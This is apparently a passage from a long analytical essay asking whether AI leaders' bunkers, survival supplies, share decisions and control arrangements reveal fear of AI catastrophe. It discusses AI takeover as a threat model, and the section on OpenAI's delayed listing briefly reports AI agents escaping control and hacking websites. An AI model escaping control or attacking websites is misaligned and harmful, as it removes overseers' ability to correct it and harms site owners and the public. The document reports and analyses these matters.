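In October 2016, when OpenAI was ten months old, *The New Yorker* published a profile of Altman in which he told some start-up founders that he prepared for survival as a hobby. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. He also had land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. In a pandemic, his backup plan was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

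Altman said the problem was that his friends talked about the end of the world when they were drunk. One scenario was someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus. He thought the chance of that happening within twenty years was no longer zero after a Dutch lab made bird flu far more contagious five years earlier. The other popular scenarios were an AI that attacks people and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

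Altman played down these preparations in an email to Business Insider. He wrote that most of his friends did not think the world would end, only that technology made it more volatile and that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". He said that Big Sur was his favourite place anyway, that the supplies appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he never expected to use them.

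Even a small risk is enough to justify this kind of purchase. Suppose the supplies cost $50,000, Altman valued his own survival at $100 million, and he thought they would raise his chance of surviving a disaster by 10 percentage points. They were then worth buying for safety alone if he put the chance of a disaster above 0.5%. If he also got $50,000 worth of fun from them, which is plausible given that he owned five racing cars, they were worth buying even if he saw no risk of disaster.

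Journalists have nevertheless treated Altman's stockpile as a sign that he fears AI. Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, described it as something he could turn to after "AI-inflicted armageddon", although he had also named two other dangers. According to RBC's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), a November 2026 *Der Spiegel* report on how AI executives were preparing for disaster said that Altman is stocking up on weapons, gold and medicines. All three were on the list he gave in 2016, which can't reflect anything he has learned from OpenAI's latest models, although a reader could easily take the stockpiling as a response to them.

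In October 2023, an interviewer at a *Wall Street Journal* conference asked Altman whether AI worried him so much that he had a bunker. According to Business Insider, he said he had "structures" but no bunker, and that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". Earlier that year he had endorsed a public statement that AI carries a risk of extinction. The two statements are consistent if he thinks no precaution would work.

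### Zuckerberg's shelter on Kauai

Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trains large AI models, has the best-documented shelter. In December 2023 *Wired* reported that he was building a 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, with more than 5,000 square feet of underground space. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound* (Smith, 2024) summarised the details. The shelter was to have its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch with a ladder, and a metal and concrete door that appeared to be blast-resistant. Almost everyone working on the compound had signed a strict non-disclosure agreement, and different building crews were not allowed to talk to each other.

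Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that his underground space in Hawaii was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement". He also said he often works from the house on Kauai and uses much of it for storage, according to HuffPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays 'Doomsday Bunker' In Hawaii As A 'Little Shelter'*. Fortune reported that he has added another 7,000 square feet of underground rooms, which some residents call bunkers, beneath his compound in Palo Alto, California.

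His denial is weak evidence, because he would probably give it whether or not it was true. A storm shelter makes sense on Kauai, which Hurricane Iniki devastated in 1992. Most basements don't have a blast-resistant door or a separate food supply, but these would be useful against burglars, kidnappers and wars as well as hurricanes.

Zuckerberg's shelter is the most elaborate known among AI leaders, but even if it is a doomsday bunker, it is poor evidence that he fears AI. He began buying land on the island in 2014, long before the AI boom. He has also dismissed Musk's fears about AI and is among the AI leaders who have publicly expressed the least worry about extinction.

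### Sutskever's bunker

In 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a group of new researchers what would happen "once we all get into the bunker". When one of them interrupted to ask which bunker he meant, he replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to an extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* quoted by Slashdot. He added that going into it would be optional. Hao drew on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025).

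Sutskever's reason for the bunker was that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who had built it would need protection. He did not suggest that the bunker would protect anyone from the AI. It might help against a foreign missile or a kidnapping, but it would work less well against the American government, which could surround it and wait for the scientists to come out.

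The remark suggests that Sutskever expected AGI to be powerful enough for states to fight over, and perhaps to arrive soon. People who expect that are more likely than others to fear a catastrophe, but many of them are enthusiastic about AGI. One researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

It was also only a remark, and nobody has reported that OpenAI built the bunker. Sutskever would presumably have expected the company to pay for it. He had no obvious reason to mislead new colleagues at a private meeting, but he may have been half joking or trying to stress how important their work was.

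The same extract contains better evidence of Sutskever's beliefs. He had spent most of his time making AI more capable, but by then he had started to spend half of it on safety. A chief scientist's time is valuable, and safety research, unlike a bunker, could help prevent an AI takeover. If 30% of chief scientists who feared a catastrophe would make that change, and 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise a 20% prior probability that he feared a catastrophe to 43%.

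### Anthropic staff and remote land

In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic employees had considered buying land in remote parts of the United States as a refuge from an AI disaster. Other outlets repeated the story in three different versions:

- Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) puts the discussions in the company's early days and states that they did not lead to a purchase.
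- The Korea Daily has tech workers buying bunkers in its headline, but its article mentions only that some Anthropic employees are scouting remote properties.
- DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), a short item written by an AI model, describes several early employees who now plan to buy land and build hidden refuges, and who discuss doomsday scenarios in a private chat channel. It adds that Anthropic responded by saying its staff hold a variety of views.

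None of the three accounts describes a completed purchase, so the headline about buying bunkers goes beyond the evidence. They also don't establish whether the talk dates from around 2021 or 2026. One of the later writers may have confused early employees with the company's early days.

The date matters, as it did with Coxon, because fear that people brought to Anthropic reveals less about what the lab knows than fear that began there. Either way, they are staff, and no version names a founder.

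Looking for land also costs little. Buying it would cost less overall than the purchase price, because the owner can use it for holidays and sell it later. An employee who paid $1 million for a plot and expected to get $900,000 back would be spending about $100,000 on safety, plus whatever the money would have earned elsewhere.

### What each preparation would protect against

The table lists the preparations these people have made or discussed, except Sutskever's bunker, and gives a rough judgement of whether each would help its owner in five kinds of disaster. "Unrest" means riots or a breakdown of public order. "Infrastructure failure" means that an AI accident or attack shuts down services such as power, payments and communications. In an AI takeover, AI systems permanently remove human control and may kill everyone.

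| Preparation | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Unrest | AI-caused infrastructure failure | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, water and batteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antibiotics | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Potassium iodide | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Gas masks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Guns | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Gold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
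| Remote land in the United States | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| House in New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Underground shelter with its own food and energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these preparations would fail. Antibiotics do not kill viruses, though they can treat the bacterial infections that often follow. A house in New Zealand helps only people who can get there, and the country closed its border to almost all foreigners when Covid-19 spread in 2020. Business Insider cites a book on wealthy preppers by Douglas Rushkoff, who thinks even proper bunkers have only a slim chance of protecting the people inside, because closed ecosystems are fragile and contamination can get in.

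Most of these preparations help people wait out a disaster. Two weeks after a nuclear explosion, radiation from the fallout has dropped to about a thousandth of its level an hour after the blast. Epidemics and riots end, and engineers repair power stations. Waiting would not help against a hostile AI that had defeated every government, because it would still be there when the food ran out and would probably have found the shelter by then.

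A shelter might help a little if the takeover were slow or failed halfway, since its owner could survive the fighting. Some people who worried about human extinction also planned for a disaster with survivors. Foundations linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had invested $500 million in Anthropic, discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there, according to The Korea Daily. The bunkers were meant for a disaster that killed between 50% and 99.99% of people. The foundations never carried out the plan.

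### Why preparing says so little about fear of a takeover

A shelter can protect against several disasters, so the threshold formula needs a term for each. Using a subscript for each kind of disaster, a leader will build one when

p₁ × L₁ × e₁ + p₂ × L₂ × e₂ + … + b > c.

If e is close to zero for an AI takeover, that term is also close to zero, however large p is, so belief in a takeover has almost no effect on the decision.

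Suppose a leader values his household's survival at $1 billion and is considering a $5 million shelter that offers no benefit besides protection. He thinks it would avert half of the loss in a severe pandemic and a thousandth of the loss in an AI takeover. The pandemic alone justifies the shelter if he puts its probability above 1%. The takeover alone would never justify it, because protection against even a certain takeover would be worth only $1 million to him. Raising his estimate of a takeover from 1% to 50% would add about $490,000 to the shelter's value, roughly as much as raising his estimate of a pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point.

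Leaders who fear a takeover and leaders who do not would therefore build shelters about equally often, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 whether or not a leader builds one. Critics who ask why a frightened executive has no bunker assume he thinks a bunker would help, but Altman has said he doesn't think it would. Saving for retirement is a better test, because savings are useful only if their owner lives to spend them.

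A shelter could help in AI catastrophes other than a takeover. It would protect against an AI-designed virus as well as it would against a natural pandemic. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September 2026 that AI in the hands of malicious people could cause a billion deaths. Someone who agreed would have a good reason to build a shelter, so building one could be some evidence of that belief. But someone who feared ordinary bird flu would build the same shelter. A leader who spoke of a large risk from AI-designed viruses but took no precautions would be slightly harder to understand. Outsiders might not know about his precautions, though, especially if he made his builders sign non-disclosure agreements.

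### How many rich people prepare

Many wealthy people outside the AI labs prepare for disaster too. Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, got a New Zealand passport, bought land there and has since moved to Argentina, Schurter reports in *Techmilliardär Peter Thiel flüchtet vor dem Weltuntergang?*. People can also move abroad to save tax or because another country suits their politics. Rising S, which sells luxury bunkers and has an interest in making them look popular, told Business Insider in 2021 that customers had ordered 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the previous five years. Those orders came before ChatGPT and the AI boom.

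Rushkoff found that some tech elites speak of "The Event". His list of what this can mean includes environmental collapse, social unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, an unstoppable virus and a computer hack that disables everything, but not a hostile AI.

The best-known estimate of how common preparation is comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. RT en Español's *Búnkeres, islas y planes espaciales* (2026), citing the German newspaper *Bild*, reports it as more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires. The figure is weak. Hoffman was guessing about people he knew, and he made the guess in a *New Yorker* article in January 2017, although RT en Español presents it as current. It covers any hideaway, and Hoffman said that getting one went along with deciding to buy a holiday home. It is also hard to know which purchases to count. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, spent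 $147 million on two mansions on a Florida island with its own police force, but nobody outside his circle can say whether he was thinking of disasters.

The billionaires in the estimate are also an imperfect comparison group. Hoffman and Thiel were both early backers of OpenAI, so some of the billionaires may have had AI in mind when they prepared.

Suppose Hoffman was right anyway, and half of the billionaires in this group prepare for disaster. If a fifth of the group fears an AI catastrophe, then out of every 100 billionaires, 50 prepare and 20 are afraid. Even if all 20 were among the 50, learning that a particular billionaire prepares would raise the probability that he fears an AI catastrophe from 20% to only 40%. If 60% of the 20 prepare, which seems more realistic, they make up 12 of the 50, and the probability rises to only 24%.

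Preparing could be stronger evidence if it were much rarer. If 10% of frightened billionaires prepared and 2% of the others did, the ratio would be 5 and the estimate would rise to 56%. But the gap would be that wide only if many of the frightened billionaires who prepare did so because of AI in particular, which is unlikely if they agree with Altman that preparing would not help.

### Holiday homes and bodyguards

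Hoffman's point about holiday homes applies to most of these cases. The *Wired* reporter who investigated Zuckerberg's compound told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that it also has a large gym, several pools, a sauna and saucer-shaped treehouses, and probably cost more than $300 million in total. The shelter branches off a tunnel between the two main mansions. Someone who wants a family estate in Hawaii can add a shelter for a small part of the total cost, so the price of the compound doesn't show how frightened Zuckerberg is.

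Even the whole $300 million would be a small expense for Zuckerberg. His fortune had passed $200 billion by 2025, and $300 million is 0.15% of that amount. The same share of $200,000 in savings would be $300. Many households spend more than that on insurance every year without expecting their house to burn down.

A strong room with its own supplies, or a remote house, also helps protect against intruders, which matters more to AI leaders than to most rich people. Meta spends more than $20 million a year protecting Zuckerberg and his family. Executives of all kinds had new reason to worry after a gunman killed the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024.

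AI leaders may also expect the public to turn on them. *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (Common Dreams, October 2026) reported that they had privately considered how people might rebel after an AI catastrophe. A leader who built a shelter for that reason would show some belief in AI disasters, though only in ones with enough survivors to revolt. But he could also want a shelter because people blame him for lost jobs and higher electricity bills.

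The timing of a purchase could help to separate these motives, because the wish for a holiday home or for protection from hurricanes and burglars does not depend on what happens inside an AI lab. If several leaders at one lab bought remote property within weeks of an alarming test result that was not yet public, a wish for holiday homes would be an unlikely explanation. Altman described his supplies before OpenAI had built a powerful model, and Zuckerberg began buying land on Kauai even earlier.

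## Declining a stake: Sam Altman and OpenAI shares

Altman's decision not to take shares in OpenAI has probably cost him billions of dollars, while his survival supplies cost him almost nothing, so the decision looks like much better evidence of what he believes. But in October 2026 he called the decision a mistake, and by then it had led many people to trust him less.

### How Altman came to own no shares

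OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shares, so at first Altman had no stake to decline. He testified in 2026 that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money, and Altman became its chief executive. The company's first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. Employees also received stakes, but Altman did not take one.

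In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate hearing that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Three years later, Musk's lawyer challenged that statement in court because Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman admitted he had one through Y Combinator, according to Tech Brew. His answer to the Senate was therefore incomplete, but OpenAI had described the Y Combinator investment as small on its website later in 2023, so he does not seem to have been hiding a large stake.

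In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company and was discussing a 7% stake for Altman. The stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation investors were then considering. Altman told staff that talk of a giant stake was untrue. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company, but not specific figures.

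OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The change removed the cap on profits and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit kept control and about 26% of the shares. Altman again received no shares. He testified that the nonprofit's stake was worth more than $200 billion, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

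Nobody knows exactly how much Altman gave up, because the size of the stake he could have had in 2019 is unknown. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December 2026, a 7% stake would be worth $87.5 billion and a 1% stake $12.5 billion. But OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, and he could not have expected a stake to become worth anywhere near that much.

### From no shares to fear of AI

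Some observers concluded that Altman must be motivated by OpenAI's mission or by fear of the technology, because he passed up a fortune. According to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), an article hostile to Altman, the usual explanation for his lack of shares was that it protected the nonprofit's purpose and kept money from tempting him to do harm.

A chief executive who thinks AI might kill everyone could decline shares so that the prospect of a fortune doesn't tempt him to release a dangerous model. People at OpenAI knew this temptation was real, because Brockman and Sutskever had admitted in 2017 that the prospect of financial returns was driving their decisions.

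People can decline a stake out of devotion to a mission, without any fear of the technology. Jimmy Wales, for example, put Wikipedia under a nonprofit when he might have made a fortune from it. People who fear AI also don't usually refuse shares. All seven founders of Anthropic own large stakes in their company, and Sutskever had one in OpenAI.

### Legal limits and existing wealth

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Altman said he declined mostly because OpenAI's board needed a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company. American law forbids a charity's directors to enrich themselves at its expense, though it lets the charity pay them reasonably for their work. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the company, and barred those directors from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

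These rules did not force Altman to decline shares. The board had eight members in March 2019, of whom Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. All three could have held stakes, because the other five would still have been a majority. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six, so only two members could hold stakes. Even then, Altman could have left the board, taken shares and remained chief executive. The rules did make shares less attractive to him, mainly because he would have had to give up board votes to hold them.

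Altman was also already rich. He told *Vanity Fair* that he used to be very motivated by money and still likes nice things, but that there is no more "stuff" he wants (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). If that was already true in 2019, declining the shares was a much smaller sacrifice than the dollar figures suggest. It would also be weaker evidence of fear, because an unworried man who did not want more money could have declined them just as easily.

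### Investments that gain from OpenAI's growth

Altman owns large stakes in OpenAI's business partners. A document shown at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. He also held $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. By then he had sold his stake in Reddit, which was worth over $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024, the same year it agreed a content deal with OpenAI. Forbes put his total fortune at $4 billion.

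Helion's value then rose sharply. 新智元, drawing on an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that by June 2026 investors valued the company at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake was worth at least $4.1 billion. It also reported that he held investments in more than 80 companies, at least ten of which had deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them.

Altman could get richer through these investments as OpenAI grew, and critics say this shows he never needed shares in the company. But he could have had the shares as well, so the investments don't explain why he declined them. The investments also don't come close to replacing what he gave up, since 1% of OpenAI would be worth about three times Forbes's May estimate of his whole fortune.

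Altman's lack of OpenAI shares arguably makes his conflict of interest over Helion worse. At the end of 2025 he owned about 31% of Helion, based on its $5.4 billion valuation. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, his stake would gain about $31 million. Owning 7% of OpenAI would offset $7 million of that gain, but without shares he would lose almost nothing. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that OpenAI overpaid. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022, but that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement in 2024. GeekWire reported that he also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, including while he chaired Helion's board.

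### Power as a motive

When *Vanity Fair* asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he said power "would be closer to true" than money. He then said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. He testified that he had considered running for governor of California in about 2017.

Declining shares could have brought Altman power as a side benefit. It let him keep his vote on decisions where investors' interests clashed with the mission, and a chief executive with nothing to gain from OpenAI's profits sounds more trustworthy to senators and idealistic recruits. But most founders who want power use shares to get it, because shares can carry votes. Altman had no shareholder votes to protect him when the board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned five days later because employees protested, which he could hardly have counted on in 2019.

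A desire for power is weak evidence of whether Altman fears AI, because a person who fears AI and one who is merely ambitious would both want to be in charge. Amodei's decision to found Anthropic is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### How a costly signal fails

A costly signal works only if observers agree on why someone without the belief would not send it, as Spence's employers do about education. Altman's observers never agreed on that. Suppose three people each start out thinking there is a 20% chance that he privately fears a catastrophe, and then learn that he owns no shares:

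| The observer's view | Worried executives who would decline | Unworried executives who would decline | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone turns down a fortune without a grave reason | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| Rich people who want power or admiration often would | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| People who decline are usually being paid in some other way, and worried people would avoid that | 5% | 10% | 11% |

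The same sacrifice pushes one observer's estimate up and another's down. More publicity for it would only drive them further apart.

Altman told *Vanity Fair* that declining equity was a mistake because most people don't think about the world that way, and that having none was, "weirdly, this big trust-destroying thing". People who can't imagine turning down so much money will look for a hidden payment, and they found his investments in Helion, Stripe and Cerebras. In May 2026 ten Republican state attorneys general cited Altman's conduct when they asked the US securities regulator to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its expected share sale, and a congressional committee asked him about OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how Musk's lawyers used the same investments to attack his credibility. Altman might have faced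 much of this even if he had held OpenAI shares, but critics could not then have accused him of using his lack of shares to deflect scrutiny.

Altman's regret suggests that he did not decline the shares mainly to keep his judgement clear. If he had, he should be happier with the decision now that OpenAI's models are far more powerful and the temptation would be far larger. But he may simply think that the loss of trust caused by declining them has done more harm than the temptation would have.

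Declining a stake is weak evidence that Altman fears AI. If 6% of chief executives who fear AI would have declined in his position, and 5% of those who don't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. A 20% prior probability that he fears AI would then rise to 23%. His decision is better evidence that he cares less about money than most founders do, at least when he can have an interesting job and a lot of influence instead.

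### The postponed share listing

On 11 September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he told *Fortune*, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported. He explained that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Public shareholders might well punish a company that paused its research, so the explanation makes sense. But there are at least three other reasons to postpone a listing, and each predicts something different:

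| Reason | When OpenAI would postpone | What it would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | After alarming evidence about AI | Slow its research, and list once safeguards had improved |
| Market conditions | When recent listings had gone badly | List once share prices recovered |
| Private funding | When private investors offered enough money at a good price | Take the money, and list when it needed more |
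| Company finances | When its losses or accounts would put off the public | Improve the figures, then list |

The timing counts against safety as the main reason for delaying the listing. Fortune (2025) cites an October 2025 Reuters report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was aiming for a 2027 listing. In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and within weeks reports appeared that it might wait until 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Ma adds that SpaceX's listing was a top consideration at the time, because its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) points out that the date had been 2027 for months while the explanations changed.

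In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Altman did later rule out listing before 2027, possibly because of safety. By then, though, OpenAI's losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, so the chance of an earlier listing was probably already small.

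Private money also seemed to be available. Four days after the interview, the *Financial Times* reported that investors had approached OpenAI about a funding round at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, and a person familiar with the talks said the money could let it put off the listing by one or two quarters. A company worried about AI risk needs money too, so raising it is not evidence against that worry. But the investors' interest suggested that OpenAI could delay the listing at little financial cost.

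By December OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that in September OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. A company with these figures would have good reason to postpone a listing even if its product were safe.

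Some evidence points to safety. AI agents had recently escaped control and hacked websites, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three days before the interview, and Altman told staff the same week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work. But OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model only two weeks earlier. Anthropic's leaders, who called for a slowdown that same weekend, went ahead with their listing in November and raised $81 billion. Either they see less conflict between public shareholders and safety than Altman does, or they thought the money was worth the conflict.

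Altman also had less to lose from waiting than most chief executives, because he had almost no shares to sell. That made it easier for him to put safety first, but also to cite safety as the reason for a delay that OpenAI needed anyway. If 95% of worried leaders and 90% of unworried ones would have postponed in these circumstances, learning of the delay raises a prior probability of 20% that Altman was worried to only 21%.

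OpenAI's next decision, when to go public, could be more informative. Brockman said in November that the company expects to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*), and Radar Digital reports that it plans to list in the first half of that year. If OpenAI's accounts improve and investors are eager, but it still waits because its models are not safe enough, it will be giving up something that a company unworried about AI risk would probably keep.

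## Keeping control: Musk, DeepMind and the Anthropic founders

Altman runs OpenAI but owns no shares in it, so he has no shareholder votes. Other leaders have fought hard for votes, and a few have given some of their power to outsiders. A leader who thinks AI might kill everyone might seek control so that nobody careless has it, or give some up because he thinks no single person should have it, himself included.

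Suppose 60% of worried founders try to control their company, 25% accept the usual terms, and 15% give much of the control to an outside body. Among unworried founders, suppose the figures are 60%, 37% and 3%. Seeking control then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of whether a founder is worried. Giving much of the control to an outside body has a ratio of 5, the same as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. These figures are guesses, but ambitious founders have plenty of reasons to seek control even if they aren't worried, and few to give it up. An arrangement is stronger evidence of worry the more it differs from what someone indifferent to the risk would have chosen.

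### Musk's demands at OpenAI

In early 2014, nearly two years before OpenAI's launch, Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, he asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive.

Brockman and Sutskever objected. In late August Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who carried messages between the two sides, told Musk that they wanted an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and told her to encourage them to go start a company.

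Two weeks later Musk offered a compromise, in an email that OpenAI has since published. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would grow to 12 members, or about 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He would appoint four of the 16, and he called that 25% of the votes his minimum comfort level. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats, so the other nine directors could outvote all the founders together. But adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, which would have let Musk's appointees keep the board small for as long as he liked.

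On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk ended the talks that day. In early 2018, he proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and when the others refused, he left the board.

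All three men said they feared that one person would control AGI. That fear led Musk to ask for control and the other two to refuse him. But the refusal also protected their own positions. In his diary that autumn, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman described the dispute as the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked what would take him to $1 billion.

Altman testified in 2026 that the others once asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children. If that is true, Musk worried less about one person controlling AI than about who that person was. Altman was a defendant with a motive to make Musk look bad, but the emails show that control mattered a great deal to Musk.

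An investor indifferent to AI risk would probably have made the same demands, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. Musk expected to provide most of the money, and people who do that usually expect most of the shares. He has also kept voting control of his rocket company, SpaceX, since long before it had anything to do with AI. In January 2024 he said he was uncomfortable building AI and robots at Tesla without about 25% of the votes, the same share as in his 2017 email. That could reflect a settled view about how much power one person should have over AI, but he was also seeking more Tesla shares at the time.

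### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and before the trial he asked that any damages go to its nonprofit and that the court remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He may have wanted this because he feared what OpenAI might build, because he owns a competing lab, or both.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises or what anyone believed about AI risk. The lawsuit is useful evidence of beliefs mainly because it made public emails, diaries and sworn testimony that the people involved had not meant to publish.

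### DeepMind's terms of sale

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Unusually, they demanded that Google set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the technology and that it not use DeepMind's work for military purposes. Facebook reportedly offered the founders more money but would not agree to an ethics board.

An indifferent seller would have taken the better offer or used it to raise Google's price. Legg had also told an interviewer in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and little known, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. If 20% of worried founders and 4% of unworried ones would have insisted on such terms, worried founders were five times as likely to do so. That ratio seems reasonable for the three of them as a group, though an unworried founder might have wanted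 the ban on military use for ordinary moral reasons.

The terms proved weak. The ethics board met in 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk present, and reportedly never met again. A few months later, Musk helped launch a rival lab. DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win more independence from Google. Among other things, they proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in April.

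The bid for independence is weaker evidence that Hassabis feared AI than the terms of sale, because founders who sell a company often want it back. Independence would have given him more freedom whether or not he feared AI, while Google kept funding DeepMind. The proposed structure is still some evidence of concern, since a founder who only wanted autonomy had no need to give up profits.

Hassabis stayed after Google refused to loosen its ties with DeepMind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put him in charge of the combined lab, which gave him more influence within the company. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He may have sincerely changed his mind about which danger was worse, but if he once thought the condition on military use was essential to preventing a catastrophe,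 he gave it up without visible resistance.

### The Anthropic founders' share

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created a more elaborate division of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, set out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
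| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's seven founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and they decide by majority how to use it. Any four of them can therefore decide such a vote, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute the 50.1%.

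*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an Anthropic founder can stay in the group after giving away 98% of their shares. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth about $550 million in early December. If all seven founders kept only that minimum, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic but still have 50.1% of the general vote, so they can keep their pledge without losing control.

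Founders leave the group if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the company removes them for cause. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that they can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Until then, successors could extend the group's control beyond the founders' own careers.

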